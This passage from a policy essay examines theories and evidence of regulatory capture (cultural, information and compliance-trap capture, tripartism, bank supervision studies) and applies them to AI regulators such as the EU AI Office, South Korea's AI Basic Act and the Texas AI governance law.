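In Stigler's theory, regulators respond to rewards. Engstrom (2013) contrasts this with newer theories of "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which an industry persuades its regulators to think as it does. James Kwak, an American law professor, developed the most detailed of these theories to explain why financial regulators relaxed so many rules before the crisis of 2007 to 2009. He thinks many of them honestly believed deregulation was good for the public, and asks why they found that belief so easy to accept.

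Kwak describes three influences on officials besides evidence and argument. Officials are more likely to accept a position when it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social circle. An official could feel one of these influences without the others. For example, a civil servant may distrust bankers as a group but still find it awkward to oppose one whose children go to school with their own.

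The evidence on group identity comes largely from experiments. Researchers sort volunteers into groups at random or by some trivial trait, then give them money to share. In one study, people gave more to members of their own group and were less likely to punish them. Trainee officers in the Swiss military, assigned to platoons at random, trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons. Kwak also describes a visit by staff of a new American consumer protection agency to a large financial institution in 2010. When an executive mistook an employee of the bank's regulator for one of the visitors, the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

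Status matters most when officials cannot judge a claim for themselves. In the 1990s, banks wanted to use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed. Regulators who might not follow the mathematics had to choose between old rules that everyone knew were crude and new methods that famous economists supported. An AI regulator faces a similar choice when a leading laboratory's researchers tell it that a new safety test has replaced an old one. The researchers may well be right, but their reputation is poor evidence about the particular test.

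Personal contact also makes a hard decision more uncomfortable. The financial blogger Steve Randy Waldman received nothing of value at a 2009 meeting at the US Treasury, but he left with more sympathy for the officials and wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little". A study of supermarket cashiers found that they adjusted their pace to colleagues who could watch them from behind, but only if their shifts overlapped often. By analogy, an official who expects to meet the same company every month has more reason to care about its opinion than one who meets it once. *Regulatory capture*, from the Australian and New Zealand school of government ANZSOG, quotes a regulator who warned in 2023 that such engagement may influence enforcement "even sub consciously".

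Dialogue could most plausibly strengthen this mechanism, because it depends on repeated contact. Kwak expects the mechanism to matter more when an issue is complex and the agency has little capacity to examine it, and both conditions are likely at a new AI regulator. But closeness does not always favour the industry. Kwak contrasts financial regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which attracts people who already want to protect the environment. Officials who joined the AI Office because they worried about dangerous models might similarly resist industry influence.

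Kwak admits that researchers can rarely prove cultural capture in a given case, because an official's beliefs always have several possible causes. The experiments show that small social cues can affect behaviour, but their volunteers were dividing a few dollars, without the lawyers, superiors and press that a regulator faces, so the results cannot show how often such cues change a regulator's decision.

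### When companies supply too much information

Supporters of dialogue value it because companies know more than officials do. Wendy Wagner, an American scholar of administrative law, argues that companies can also weaken a regulator by telling it too much. She calls this "information capture" and, in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), traces it to the failure of Congress and the courts to require any filtering of what participants submit.

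The process can happen without bribery or friendship. American agencies must take every submission into account when they write a rule, so a company has a reason to submit more than it needs to. Officials spend their time working through the material. Consumer groups and other outsiders lack the resources to keep up, and some give up. In a shorter version of the article, Wagner writes that agency decisions become hard for all but the best-informed insiders to understand. She adds that some of the legal doctrines responsible were meant to make government more open.

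Companies also gain influence over what the regulator thinks about. According to Kwak, people with too much to read fall back on shortcuts, which can mislead them. One is to accept the company's own summary. Suppose a model provider sends the AI Office a thousand pages of test results, most of them about whether the model helps people make weapons. Even if every page is accurate, officials who spend a month on them have a month less to ask why the provider did not test whether the model can evade human control.

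Wagner's argument applies only partly to compliance dialogues. She wrote about American rulemaking, where participants fill the record with material partly because of how agencies and courts must treat it. Officials have no comparable duty in an informal meeting, so they can tell a company to send ten pages instead of a thousand. They can also ask every provider the same questions, which makes omissions easier to spot. The danger is greatest if officials let each company decide what its meetings will cover.

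### What companies learn from inaction

Companies can come to expect leniency even if officials remain independent, well informed and privately determined to act. Companies see only what the regulator does, so if it leaves breaches unpunished, they may conclude that it always will.

A regulator's inaction is informative only if it could have acted. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, makes this precise. The following numbers are an illustration, and they do not estimate what any company thinks of the AI Office. A company believes that its regulator is either soft, in which case it never punishes, or tough. At first it considers the two equally likely. After seeing some evidence E, it should revise the probability that the regulator is soft to:

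P(soft | E) = P(soft) × P(E | soft) / [P(soft) × P(E | soft) + P(tough) × P(E | tough)]

During a year in which the regulator has no powers, it punishes nobody, whether it is soft or tough. The lack of punishment is equally likely in either case, so the probability that the regulator is soft stays at 50%.

Now the regulator gains its powers, and it knows that the company is in breach. Suppose that a tough regulator would punish the breach with probability one half in each quarter. It would therefore let two quarters pass without acting with probability ½ × ½ = 0.25, whereas a soft regulator would certainly do so. After two quiet quarters, the probability that the regulator is soft is:

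(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.80

A promise of amnesty for early breaches can also make a company think the regulator is more likely to be soft. Suppose a soft regulator would make this promise with probability 0.8, and a tough one with probability 0.5. Tough regulators sometimes make such promises because they want companies to speak freely. If the company initially thought both types equally likely, the promise raises the probability it assigns to a soft regulator from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%.

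| What the company sees | Probability that the regulator is soft |
|---|---|
| A year in which the regulator has no powers | 50% |
| The same year, with an amnesty promise | 62% |
| One quarter of inaction with powers | 67% |
| Two quarters of inaction with powers | 80% |
| An amnesty promise, then two quarters of inaction with powers | 86% |
| Four quarters of inaction with powers | 94% |

In this example, the company learns more from one quarter in which the regulator has powers but takes no action than from the whole year without powers, even if that year included a promise of amnesty. For the AI Office, the months that mattered most for its reputation began on 2 August 2026. A grace period set by statute should also do less harm than one the regulator chooses, because companies can learn from a regulator's decision not to use powers it already has.

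Dialogue affects what a company thinks the regulator knows. Suppose the company sees an even chance that officials have noticed its breach. After four quarters without enforcement, its estimate of the probability that the regulator is soft rises to only 65%, since officials may not know about the breach. If the company had described the breach to them in a meeting, it could not explain their inaction that way, and its estimate would rise to 94%. A regulator that learns about breaches through dialogue and does not act on them may damage its reputation more than one that never asked.

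The result depends heavily on how quickly a tough regulator would act. A full case can easily take more than a year. If a tough regulator would punish a known breach with a probability of only 0.1 per quarter, four quiet quarters raise the probability that the regulator is lenient from 50% to just 60%. Companies with experienced lawyers will make some allowance for this delay. The regulator can also show that it is acting by announcing a case when it opens, long before it is ready to impose a fine. A confidential demand for documents shows this only to the company that receives it.

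Early penalties are especially valuable in the model. Suppose now that a soft regulator punishes someone for show with probability 0.1 per quarter, while a tough one still punishes someone with probability 0.5. A penalty in the first quarter lowers the probability that the regulator is soft from 50% to 17%. The same penalty after two quiet quarters leaves it at 39%. The model ignores the possibility that a regulator that rushes and then loses in court could look weaker than if it had waited.

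Reputation may also matter less than the arithmetic implies. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed 410 chief executives of small organisations that ran nursing homes and compared their answers with official compliance records. Executives complied somewhat better if they thought inspectors were likely to detect a breach, but their beliefs about the likelihood or severity of punishment made no such difference. If AI companies behaved similarly, a regulator that inspected them closely but seldom punished them could still do much good. But nursing-home regulators had a narrow range of sanctions, so the study is weaker evidence about companies that could face fines in the billions.

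Parker and Vibeke Nielsen got different results when they surveyed Australian businesses about their competition regulator. Seeing the regulator as a threat had some influence on how companies managed compliance. The minority of companies that saw it as both strong and fair had better compliance management and better attitudes towards the law. Toughness therefore seems to matter, but companies also judge whether the regulator uses it fairly.

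### The compliance trap

A regulator may understand all this and still hesitate, because toughness can reduce its political support. Parker (2006), in *The "Compliance" Trap*, studied how the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) acted between 1997 and 2003 against cartels, in which rival companies secretly fix prices or divide up customers. She drew on 83 interviews with officials, lawyers and business people. She focused on four cases that the interviewees regarded as among the ACCC's most successful, reasoning that problems found there were likely to be widespread.

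The ACCC started with too little power to deter companies. In a case involving fire protection companies, the estimated profits from the cartel were more than fifty times the penalties. Officials made up for this with publicity and long investigations, and insisted that companies admit what they had done. The transport company TNT settled in one afternoon for A$6 million, down from the ACCC's opening figure of A$23 million. A company insider told Parker that weekly newspaper coverage may have been a stronger reason to settle than the legal costs. TNT then announced that it had acted "purely for commercial reasons" and accepted no guilt.

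Companies expected to settle by negotiating in private, paying a modest penalty and moving on, while the ACCC wanted a court order and the freedom to tell the public that cartels did serious harm. Robert Wilson, who ran an electrical transformer manufacturer, cooperated from the first day and said he had joined the cartel to save jobs. The ACCC's chairman, Allan Fels, told the press that the cartel had raised everyone's electricity prices, although the ACCC had not presented evidence of this in court.

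Large companies took their complaints to ministers. A government review followed and led to changes in the ACCC's procedures. The government reappointed Fels for three years and eight months instead of the usual five. It also declined to reappoint his deputy and left the post vacant for three years. Fels's successor was much more acceptable to business.

Parker describes a "compliance trap" that arises when politicians and the public do not regard a breach as seriously wrong. A lenient regulator then changes nothing, while a tough one provokes a campaign that weakens it. No enforcement technique can get the regulator out of the trap, because it lacks political support. She suggests that most regulators respond by giving way to business most of the time and taking only the worst cases to court, a formalism that "verges on industry capture".

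The trap gives a regulator a reason to prolong dialogue even after it gains the power to punish. Parker expects disputes about what compliance means to be common in the early years, and even decades, of a new law. The AI Act is at that stage, and its critics include governments and companies whose cooperation the AI Office needs. An official who delays the first fine may therefore be protecting the AI Office rather than acting out of sympathy for the company, but outsiders cannot tell which.

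However, Parker's evidence does not show that dialogue creates the problem. Lawyers in her study complained that the ACCC sent formal demands for evidence without telephoning beforehand: "They don't call first or anything." Their clients expected gentle treatment even though the ACCC had not spent a year in dialogue with them. A regulator that has spent a year telephoning first could face stronger complaints of the same kind.

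The ACCC's toughness did have benefits. Interviewees described a generational change in managers' attitudes to competition law over twenty years, and the government later announced that it would make cartels a crime, with little resistance from big business. Parker infers part of the link between lobbying and the ACCC's loss of senior staff. The four cases, all from one agency, show that a regulator can win its cases and still lose its leaders, but not how often regulators fall into this trap.

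### How strong is the evidence of capture?

Carpenter and Moss require proof of capture to show that an industry deliberately moved policy away from the public interest. Such proof is much rarer than allegations of capture. They compare weak allegations to a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim argue with his son a few days before. The argument makes the son a suspect, but no court should convict him on that evidence. A regulator's friendly meetings with companies, followed by a year without fines, are about as weak as evidence of capture.

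The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to American limits on cotton dust in factories once they had complied, and inferred that they now valued the rule because it kept out new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule could have survived because it was popular, because American institutions make any law hard to change, or because of inertia. Similarly, a regulator may issue no fines after a period of dialogue because it has grown lenient, because it lacks staff, because its cases are unfinished, or because companies are complying.

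Kwak's opening example shows how hard it can be to identify the public interest. In the 1990s a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which freed the bank from California's limits. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. This looks like capture, though Kwak concedes that one could argue in good faith that sparing banks fifty sets of state rules would make credit cheaper for everybody.

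Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture may be too strict for practical use. Philip Wallach's review of the book calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and notes that Carpenter and Moss themselves admit that probably no case satisfies it without controversy. Such a strict test protects against false accusations but is poor at warning of capture. Someone designing a dialogue period does not need to prove capture before keeping minutes or sending a second official to meetings, since these precautions take little effort.

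The most direct evidence on individual officials is reassuring about enforcement. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) studied inspectors in the Australian nursing-home system that the 410 chief executives described. It examined whether the inspectors' attitudes, earlier jobs in the industry or hopes of working there later explained how toughly they enforced the rules.

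They found three statistically distinct forms of capture, so an inspector could show one without the others. Some inspectors identified with the industry, some sympathised with the difficulties homes faced in meeting the standards, and some had little appetite for tough enforcement. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. Identification and sympathy were associated with hoping to get a job in the industry, not with having worked in it before.

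Inspectors' attitudes and career histories explained little about how tough they were in practice. An inspector could sympathise with a nursing home and still report its failings. Makkai and Braithwaite conclude that capture is "a situational problem that requires situational solutions", and they consider limits on hiring from the industry a flawed policy. This matters for AI because many of the people able to check a developer's claims have worked for a developer. On this view, a regulator should worry less about where its officials used to work than about the conditions in which they make decisions, such as whether the person who runs the dialogue with a company also decides whether to open a case against it.

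They also found that, over time, tougher inspectors were more likely than softer ones to leave the agency. A regulator could therefore grow more lenient even if none of its officials changed their minds. The result would resemble Bernstein's ageing agency, though the cause is different. One year of dialogue is probably too short for this to matter much, but a regulator that relies mainly on dialogue for many years may lose the people who know how to use other methods.

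The study also concerns inspectors who visited small organisations. A decision to fine one of the world's largest companies would go to senior officials and politicians, who face the pressures that Parker described. The inspectors' ability to separate sympathy from enforcement is therefore weak evidence that their superiors would let them act.

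## The case that the terms of the dialogue decide the outcome

A third view is that whether dialogue teaches companies to comply or corrupts officials depends on its terms, such as who attends, what goes on record, when it ends and what happens to a company that breaks its commitments. This view draws heavily on Ayres and Braithwaite, who followed their case for persuasion with a chapter on how to prevent it from leading to capture.

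Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is "tripartism", which makes a public-interest group a full party to dealings between regulator and company. The group sees everything the regulator sees and takes part when the two sides negotiate a deal. If the regulator fails to act, the group can itself sue or prosecute the company. Ayres and Braithwaite define such groups broadly, to include environmental and consumer organisations, trade unions that defend their members' safety, and even trade associations whose members buy the product. Car rental firms, for example, might be good at holding carmakers to quality standards.

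### Why cooperation and capture grow together

In Scholz's model, a regulator and a company cooperate because they expect to meet again. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that the same expectation makes a corrupt bargain worthwhile. An official who regularly meets the same manager can collect repeated bribes, and each can slowly test whether the other can be trusted before taking a serious risk. This is why people who suspect police corruption look first at the squads that deal with gambling and prostitution, where officers keep meeting the same offenders, rather than at murder detectives.

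The study of 96 Australian agencies suggested that corruption was more likely where an agency both stayed close to its industry and regularly punished it. A company has little reason to bribe an official who cannot punish it. Ayres and Braithwaite call the data on corruption "highly speculative", but if the reasoning is right, the risk of corruption rises when a dialogue period ends, because officials who have spent a year getting to know a company can then offer it leniency.

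The usual remedies for regulatory capture also make cooperation harder. Frequent staff rotation ends relationships before either side can benefit from behaving well, and a strict rulebook prevents officials from accepting a cheaper way to achieve the same result. Ayres and Braithwaite would keep both the relationships and officials' discretion, and let a third party monitor how officials use them.

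### When sympathy does harm

Some sympathy for companies is useful because it stops officials from making pointless demands. Ayres and Braithwaite represent capture as the weight an official gives to the company's interest, written as w in the formulas. At 0, the official cares only about the public purpose of the law, and at 1, only about the company.

The earlier payoffs of 5 (T), 3 (R) and 1 (P) can show the effect if they apply to both sides, and if the side that the other exploits receives 0 (S). An official who tolerates evasion values the result at 5w, since the company gets 5 and the public gets nothing. Punishing the company gives both sides 1, so the official values it at 1 whatever the weight. The official therefore stops punishing evasion when

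w > (P − S) / (T − S) = (1 − 0) / (5 − 0) = 0.2

An official may also make the opposite mistake and insist on every rule when the company is already cooperating. The official values that at 5(1 − w), compared with 3 for cooperating, and therefore gives it up when

w > (T − R) / (T − S) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 0) = 0.4

| Weight on the company's interest | Value of tolerating evasion | Value of punishing evasion | Value of over-strictness with a cooperative company | Value of cooperating with it |
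|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |

With these numbers, it takes less sympathy for an official to let evaders off than to treat cooperative companies reasonably. At a weight of 0.3, the official lets evaders off but is still too strict with companies that cooperate. If mutual cooperation is instead worth 4 and mutual hostility 2, the thresholds swap places, and an official with the same weight punishes evaders and treats cooperative companies reasonably. The same degree of sympathy can therefore produce good or bad enforcement, depending on the payoffs.

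Ayres and Braithwaite want to preserve the useful kind of sympathy, which they call efficient capture. They suggest relying partly on professional norms, so that colleagues disapprove of an official who is too lenient with cheats or who hounds a cooperative company.

A third party makes it more expensive for a company to escape punishment, because the company has to win over everyone who could take action. In the original illustration, a company receives 5 per period instead of 3 if the regulator tolerates evasion, a gain of 2. Suppose that winning over each party costs 0.8 per period. The company's net gain is then 1.2 if it faces the regulator alone, and 0.4 if it also has to win over one group. With two groups it loses 0.4, so it has no reason to try. In practice, some activists will refuse any offer, and members who discover that their leaders have been won over can replace them or start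 a rival group.

A third-party group can also help an official be firm without damaging the relationship with the company. The official can tell the company that the group will go to court if the agency does not impose a penalty. Ayres and Braithwaite report that regulators already do something similar when they leak information to groups that will press them to act.

### Can outsiders do the job?

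One objection is that outsiders may not understand the technology. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that tripartism fails if the weaker party has neither power nor information. They describe Joseph Rees's 1988 study of American workplaces where joint committees of workers and managers took over much of the safety inspection. The committees settled most problems quickly, but in serious disputes managers sometimes announced what the rules required and the workers deferred.

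They reply that the state should pay for groups to hire technical experts and lawyers. They do not expect consumer representatives to match industry specialists, but think the specialists will take more care if somebody in the discussions can raise the alarm. Outsiders may also know things that officials do not. An inspector may visit a nursing home once a year, whereas the residents know every day whether their food arrives cold. Businesses that build products on an AI model could play a similar role, because they use the model constantly and employ engineers. But they depend on the provider for access, and they are better placed to notice that a model is unreliable than that it could help someone make a weapon.

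Secrecy is a harder problem for AI. Full tripartism would give the public interest group everything the regulator sees, which could include a model's weights or test results on biological weapons. Providers would object, and governments should also object to sharing some of this material. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that two parties may sometimes meet privately, as long as all the parties later discuss any agreement openly. An AI regulator could similarly disclose what a company has promised to test but withhold dangerous results. It could also let a few vetted experts see the withheld results, but a company would find it easier to win over a few experts than an open field of competing groups.

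Outsiders may also be too aggressive. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that shutting them out is partly the cause, since a group that cannot tell whether a company is cooperating does best to attack it regardless. They discuss a 1991 study in which Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement across 34 American states and found it less effective where labour was more involved. But the study measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, and poor enforcement may have caused the complaints.

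*Self-interest and responsive regulation* makes the broader objection that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the subtle and varied ways interest groups exert influence, so giving these groups regulatory powers is unlikely to serve the general welfare. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that companies or political parties can capture the groups, and rely on competition between groups to limit the damage. They also describe their case for tripartism as purely theoretical. Braithwaite has since made a stronger claim on his website, that regulation without a third party "will be captured and corrupted by money power". The evidence, including his own nursing-home research with Makkai, does not support a prediction that firm.

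### Other safeguards

A regulator that cannot bring in outsiders can still change the terms of its dialogue. The evidence for most of these safeguards is indirect, and some conflict with one another.

**A fixed end date** should stop temporary tolerance from becoming permanent, but only if companies believe the date will hold. Even a small doubt can undo much of its effect. In the earlier illustration, the more patient company only narrowly chose to comply during a twelve-month wait, with a weight of 0.54 against a threshold of 0.5. A second year of waiting would reduce the weight to 0.29. If the company sees more than about a 16% chance of that extension, its average weight falls below the threshold and it does better to evade from the start. Legislators can make the date more credible by putting it in the statute, though they could still amend it later.

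**Written and published advice** should make secret favours harder and expose inconsistent treatment. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Robert Kagan's study of the agency that ran the American wage and price freeze of 1971. Applicants were twice as likely to get an accommodating response when they appeared in person as when they wrote, and this held for small businesses, giant corporations and unions. Applicants with stronger cases may have been more willing to make the trip, and Kagan thought meetings forced officials to consider whether a decision was fair. Even so, the result is a reason to put requests and answers in writing.

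Published records can be effective even if few people read them. When Braithwaite headed Australia's federation of consumer organisations, few people read its representatives' reports about government committees, but those who did sometimes forced a representative out. Publication may, however, make companies less candid. A regulator can reduce this problem by publishing its advice and its interpretation of the law without publishing everything the company admitted.

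**Staff rotation** should keep officials from growing too attached to a company or relying on a corrupt arrangement with one of its managers. But some of what they have learned is lost when they move, and in a field with few experts, their replacement could need several months to understand the company's models. Agencies have long used rotation against corruption, but that doesn't prove it works. Bank supervision offers a more direct test, because some supervisors rotate between banks.

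Separating advisers from enforcers means that the official who told a company its plan was acceptable does not later decide whether to punish it for following that plan. An adviser may want to defend the advice or protect the relationship. Makkai and Braithwaite's conclusion that capture depends on the situation supports this precaution, but they did not test separation itself. If the advisers share nothing, the enforcers must gather the information again, and the company can ignore advice from people who cannot escalate. But companies will treat every meeting as part of an investigation if everything they say is passed on. A sensible compromise is to tell companies beforehand which information advisers will share with enforcers, and to let someone outside the dialogue decide whether to open a case.

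**Binding commitments** should prevent a company from agreeing to something in a meeting and then forgetting it. Ayres and Braithwaite propose a strong version called enforced self-regulation. Each company writes rules for its own circumstances, the regulator approves them or sends them back, and interest groups can comment. The company can then be punished for breaking the approved rules. Its compliance director must tell the regulator whenever management overrules the compliance staff, and failing to do so is a crime.

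In a related arrangement, American mine regulators have agreed ventilation and roof plans with individual mines and notified the miners' representatives. Article 93(3) of the AI Act likewise lets the Commission make some commitments binding. The regulator still needs enough expertise to recognise when a company has written an easy rule for itself.

### When companies keep their promises

The most direct evidence on voluntary commitments comes from American environmental regulation. In 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its Audit Policy, which waives or reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. By joining, a company in effect promises to police itself. It may intend to keep that promise, or it may only want a lower penalty and a better reputation.

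In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) tested which features of a facility and its legal environment predicted real improvement in compliance after a promise to self-regulate. They treated the promise as a symbolic commitment and used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution.

Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when the facilities had made those promises without an explicit threat of sanctions. People usually count both surveillance and threats as tough regulation, but surveillance went with more promise-keeping and explicit threats with less. Short and Toffel argue that close attention can reinforce a company's own wish to comply, while an explicit threat can undermine it.

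This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's account of managers' resentment, but another possible explanation is that companies that promise to reform only after a threat cared less about compliance to begin with. The EPA also did not assign inspections or threats at random, so the study cannot show how the same facility would have behaved under different treatment.

Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through on their promises. A regulator should therefore be most sceptical of promises from the companies that most need to improve. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can make use of companies' existing motives but cannot replace traditional enforcement based on deterrence.

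The Audit Policy also shows how a regulator can weaken a promise by rewarding it too early. Facilities that disclosed violations became less likely to face inspection, even though close surveillance was one of the conditions that made promises credible. Companies also used the policy more to disclose failures to report than to disclose serious emissions. By analogy, an AI regulator that watched a company less closely as soon as it signed a code would remove the condition under which the company was most likely to honor it. The regulator would do better to accept the promise without threats and then check closely whether the company kept it.

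### What AI regimes have chosen

Governments have chosen very different terms for dealing with AI companies. None of the following arrangements has yet produced data showing whether its terms improve later compliance.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the government suspended fines and fact-finding investigations for at least a year and set up a support desk for companies. According to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*, the Ministry of Science and ICT expected to depart from the suspension only in exceptional circumstances. The ministry also planned a task force to consider changes to the law and its guidelines, which gave companies another reason to wait before investing in compliance.

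The ministry chose this suspension, whereas legislators set the EU's by statute. Critics saw the choice as a sign of the government's priorities. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents describing the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Judging by Short and Toffel's evidence, suspending investigations may be a bigger mistake than suspending fines, because it removes much of the surveillance that helped companies keep their commitments.

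The penalties are also small. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* puts the maximum fine for failing to label generative AI at 30 million won, or about $20,400. That may worry a start-up but would hardly affect a large developer. Companies can also be fined for defying corrective orders or refusing inspections, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley.

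Cho (2026), in *"Interpretive Gaps" Across the AI Basic Act*, reports that the support desk had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026, 212 of them about transparency duties. Companies were still confused about when to label AI-generated content and which systems counted as "high-impact". The figures show that companies used the desk, but not whether they understood the answers or changed their products.

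The end date is now in doubt. *Employers Call for Longer Suspension of AI Basic Act Sanctions* (Kim, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that the Korea Enterprises Federation had asked the government to extend the suspension, which was due to end the following month. The federation argued that fines would cause confusion while detailed standards were unsettled. Smaller companies and start-ups also said they were not ready.

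Unclear rules are a good reason to delay punishment, but extending the suspension would also reward companies that had waited. In the earlier illustration of how companies judge a regulator, a second, equally informative promise of leniency would raise companies' estimate of the probability that the regulator is soft from 62% to 72%. The government could limit this effect by extending the suspension only for duties it has not yet explained, and by resuming investigations on time.

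Britain and the US federal government have bodies that evaluate AI models but cannot fine developers or order them to withhold a model. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. Both rely on developers' voluntary cooperation to test models before release.

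These arrangements are closer to an extreme form of separating advisers from enforcers than to dialogue periods in the strict sense. No legal duty is suspended during the tests, and no date is set for the evaluators to gain the power to impose sanctions. A company can show evaluators a weakness without handing evidence to an official who might fine it, and the evaluators can build expertise without having to win cases. But a company that dislikes the questions can stop cooperating, which gives the evaluators a reason to avoid upsetting it. Both bodies have published findings about models, but the findings do not include how often a test led a company to change a model or delay its release.

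The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives companies a chance to correct each violation before they are sued. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and he or she must send the company a written notice and wait 60 days before suing. The company can avoid the lawsuit if, within those 60 days, it fixes the violation, explains in writing how it did so, provides supporting documents and changes its internal policies to prevent a repetition. A company that does not meet these conditions, or that breaks its written statement, faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 per violation. The range is $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation that a court finds the company could not have fixed.

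The written statement is a useful safeguard because it lets the attorney general enforce a company's promise. But the right to cure has no end date, so a company knows it will usually get a warning before any penalty. As in the earlier case of full forgiveness at the deadline, even a patient company may do better by waiting. The incentive to comply early must then come from elsewhere, such as customers, publicity or the cost of changing a product within 60 days. The law has been in force for less than a year, and there are no data yet on whether companies comply before a notice arrives or wait for one.

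## Does closeness make a regulator lenient? Evidence from bank supervision

American bank supervisors talk to banks year-round, mostly in private, and seldom impose public sanctions. Their work resembles a permanent dialogue period, and researchers have measured it better than any other kind of close supervision. Examiners give every bank a numerical rating, and banks file accounts every quarter. Economists have also studied confidential records of the ratings and the hours examiners spend on each bank.

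Unlike the AI Office in its first year, bank supervisors always had the power to punish, so a bank that ignored friendly advice risked an order or a fine. The banking evidence can therefore help show whether officials become reluctant to use their powers on firms they know well, a question that has applied to the AI Office since it gained its powers in August 2026. It is much less useful for understanding how companies behave while a regulator has no powers.

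### From a private finding to a public order

Supervisors of a large bank meet its managers frequently, read its internal reports and examine the bank. They rate it from 1 (least worrying) to 5 (most worrying). When they find a problem, they most often issue a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention", according to *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016), a study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

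The finding describes the problem in detail and generally sets a timetable. The bank draws up a plan, and the supervisors approve it and check progress against it. If the bank is too slow, the supervisors can escalate to a memorandum of understanding, which is normally confidential, and then to written agreements, cease-and-desist orders and fines. They can also restrict the bank's growth, dividends or mergers. The Federal Reserve publishes its formal enforcement actions but generally keeps the earlier steps confidential.

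Bank supervisors have the middle layers of the enforcement pyramid, the steps between persuasion and severe penalties, and can use them early because a private finding provokes little public controversy. But because these findings are private, outsiders cannot tell, until something goes wrong, whether a supervisor is being patient or is reluctant to act.

### The same banks under two supervisors

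American banks can partly choose who supervises them, so simply comparing banks under strict and lenient supervisors would be misleading. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the federal supervisor of savings banks, after its previous regulators objected to its property appraisals and to a risky type of mortgage. If a bank that wants to take risks picks a lenient supervisor, the supervisor may not have caused the bank's later losses.

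Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found a way around this problem. Since the mid-1990s, many banks with a state charter have alternated between a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). They switch every 12 or 18 months, depending on their size. Because the calendar decides who examines the bank, the researchers could compare the ratings that each supervisor gave the same bank. They studied 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010, using this model:

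Rating = bank's usual level + level for that quarter + β × federal + unexplained variation

Here "federal" is 1 if a federal supervisor led the examination and 0 if a state supervisor did. The estimate of β was 0.095, so federal supervisors gave worse ratings. The difference is about a third of the typical variation in one bank's rating over time. Ratings usually move one notch at a time, so the estimate is roughly equivalent to one examination in ten ending a notch worse because a federal supervisor led it.

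The changes in ratings follow the same pattern:

| Change in rating | Federal supervisors | State supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades | 3,665 (62%) | 2,281 (38%) |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 1,886 (69%) | 844 (31%) |
| Upgrades | 1,332 (45%) | 1,619 (55%) |

State supervisors also partly reversed federal downgrades. On average, a bank's rating worsened by 0.07 of a notch at its first federal examination and improved by 0.05 of a notch at the state examination that followed.

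The gap was widest for the quality of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion, and narrowest for its liquidity, or ability to meet withdrawals. Much of the AI Act also calls for discretion. Officials can check fairly mechanically whether a provider has published a summary of its training content, but they have to use their judgement to decide whether it has assessed a model's risks adequately. If AI officials become lenient, it is likely to show first in these discretionary decisions.

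Under the tougher federal supervisors, banks held slightly more capital, reported slightly lower profits and admitted to more bad loans, while their lending grew at the same pace. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived. Companies evidently prepare for a strict regulator they know is coming, and the case for a dialogue period depends on this. But unlike AI providers, these banks had already seen their regulator at work.

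The leniency may have done harm. The gap between federal and state ratings was larger in states where more banks failed. A bank whose past ratings had a gap one standard deviation larger was 40% more likely to later become a "problem bank", one rated 4 or 5. Agarwal and colleagues caution that these are correlations, and that a state with no problem banks might be taking too few risks.

"Inconsistent Regulators" also considers whether banks confided in the friendly state examiner because they feared the federal one, which would support having one group of officials advise companies and another punish them. The evidence suggests otherwise. State supervisors undid federal downgrades, and they were softest when the local economy was weak and banks most needed scrutiny. Ratings also became more lenient when alternating exams replaced a system in which both supervisors were involved in every exam.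 However, Congress introduced alternation to reduce paperwork, not to draw out information. A regulator that deliberately shared what its advisers learned with its enforcers might do better.

### Why state supervisors were softer

State supervisors are closer to their banks than federal supervisors are. They work in the same state, answer to its politicians, and often advertise their "accessibility" as a reason to choose a state charter. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether state supervisors were lenient because they cared about the local economy, because they lacked resources, or because banks had corrupted or captured them.

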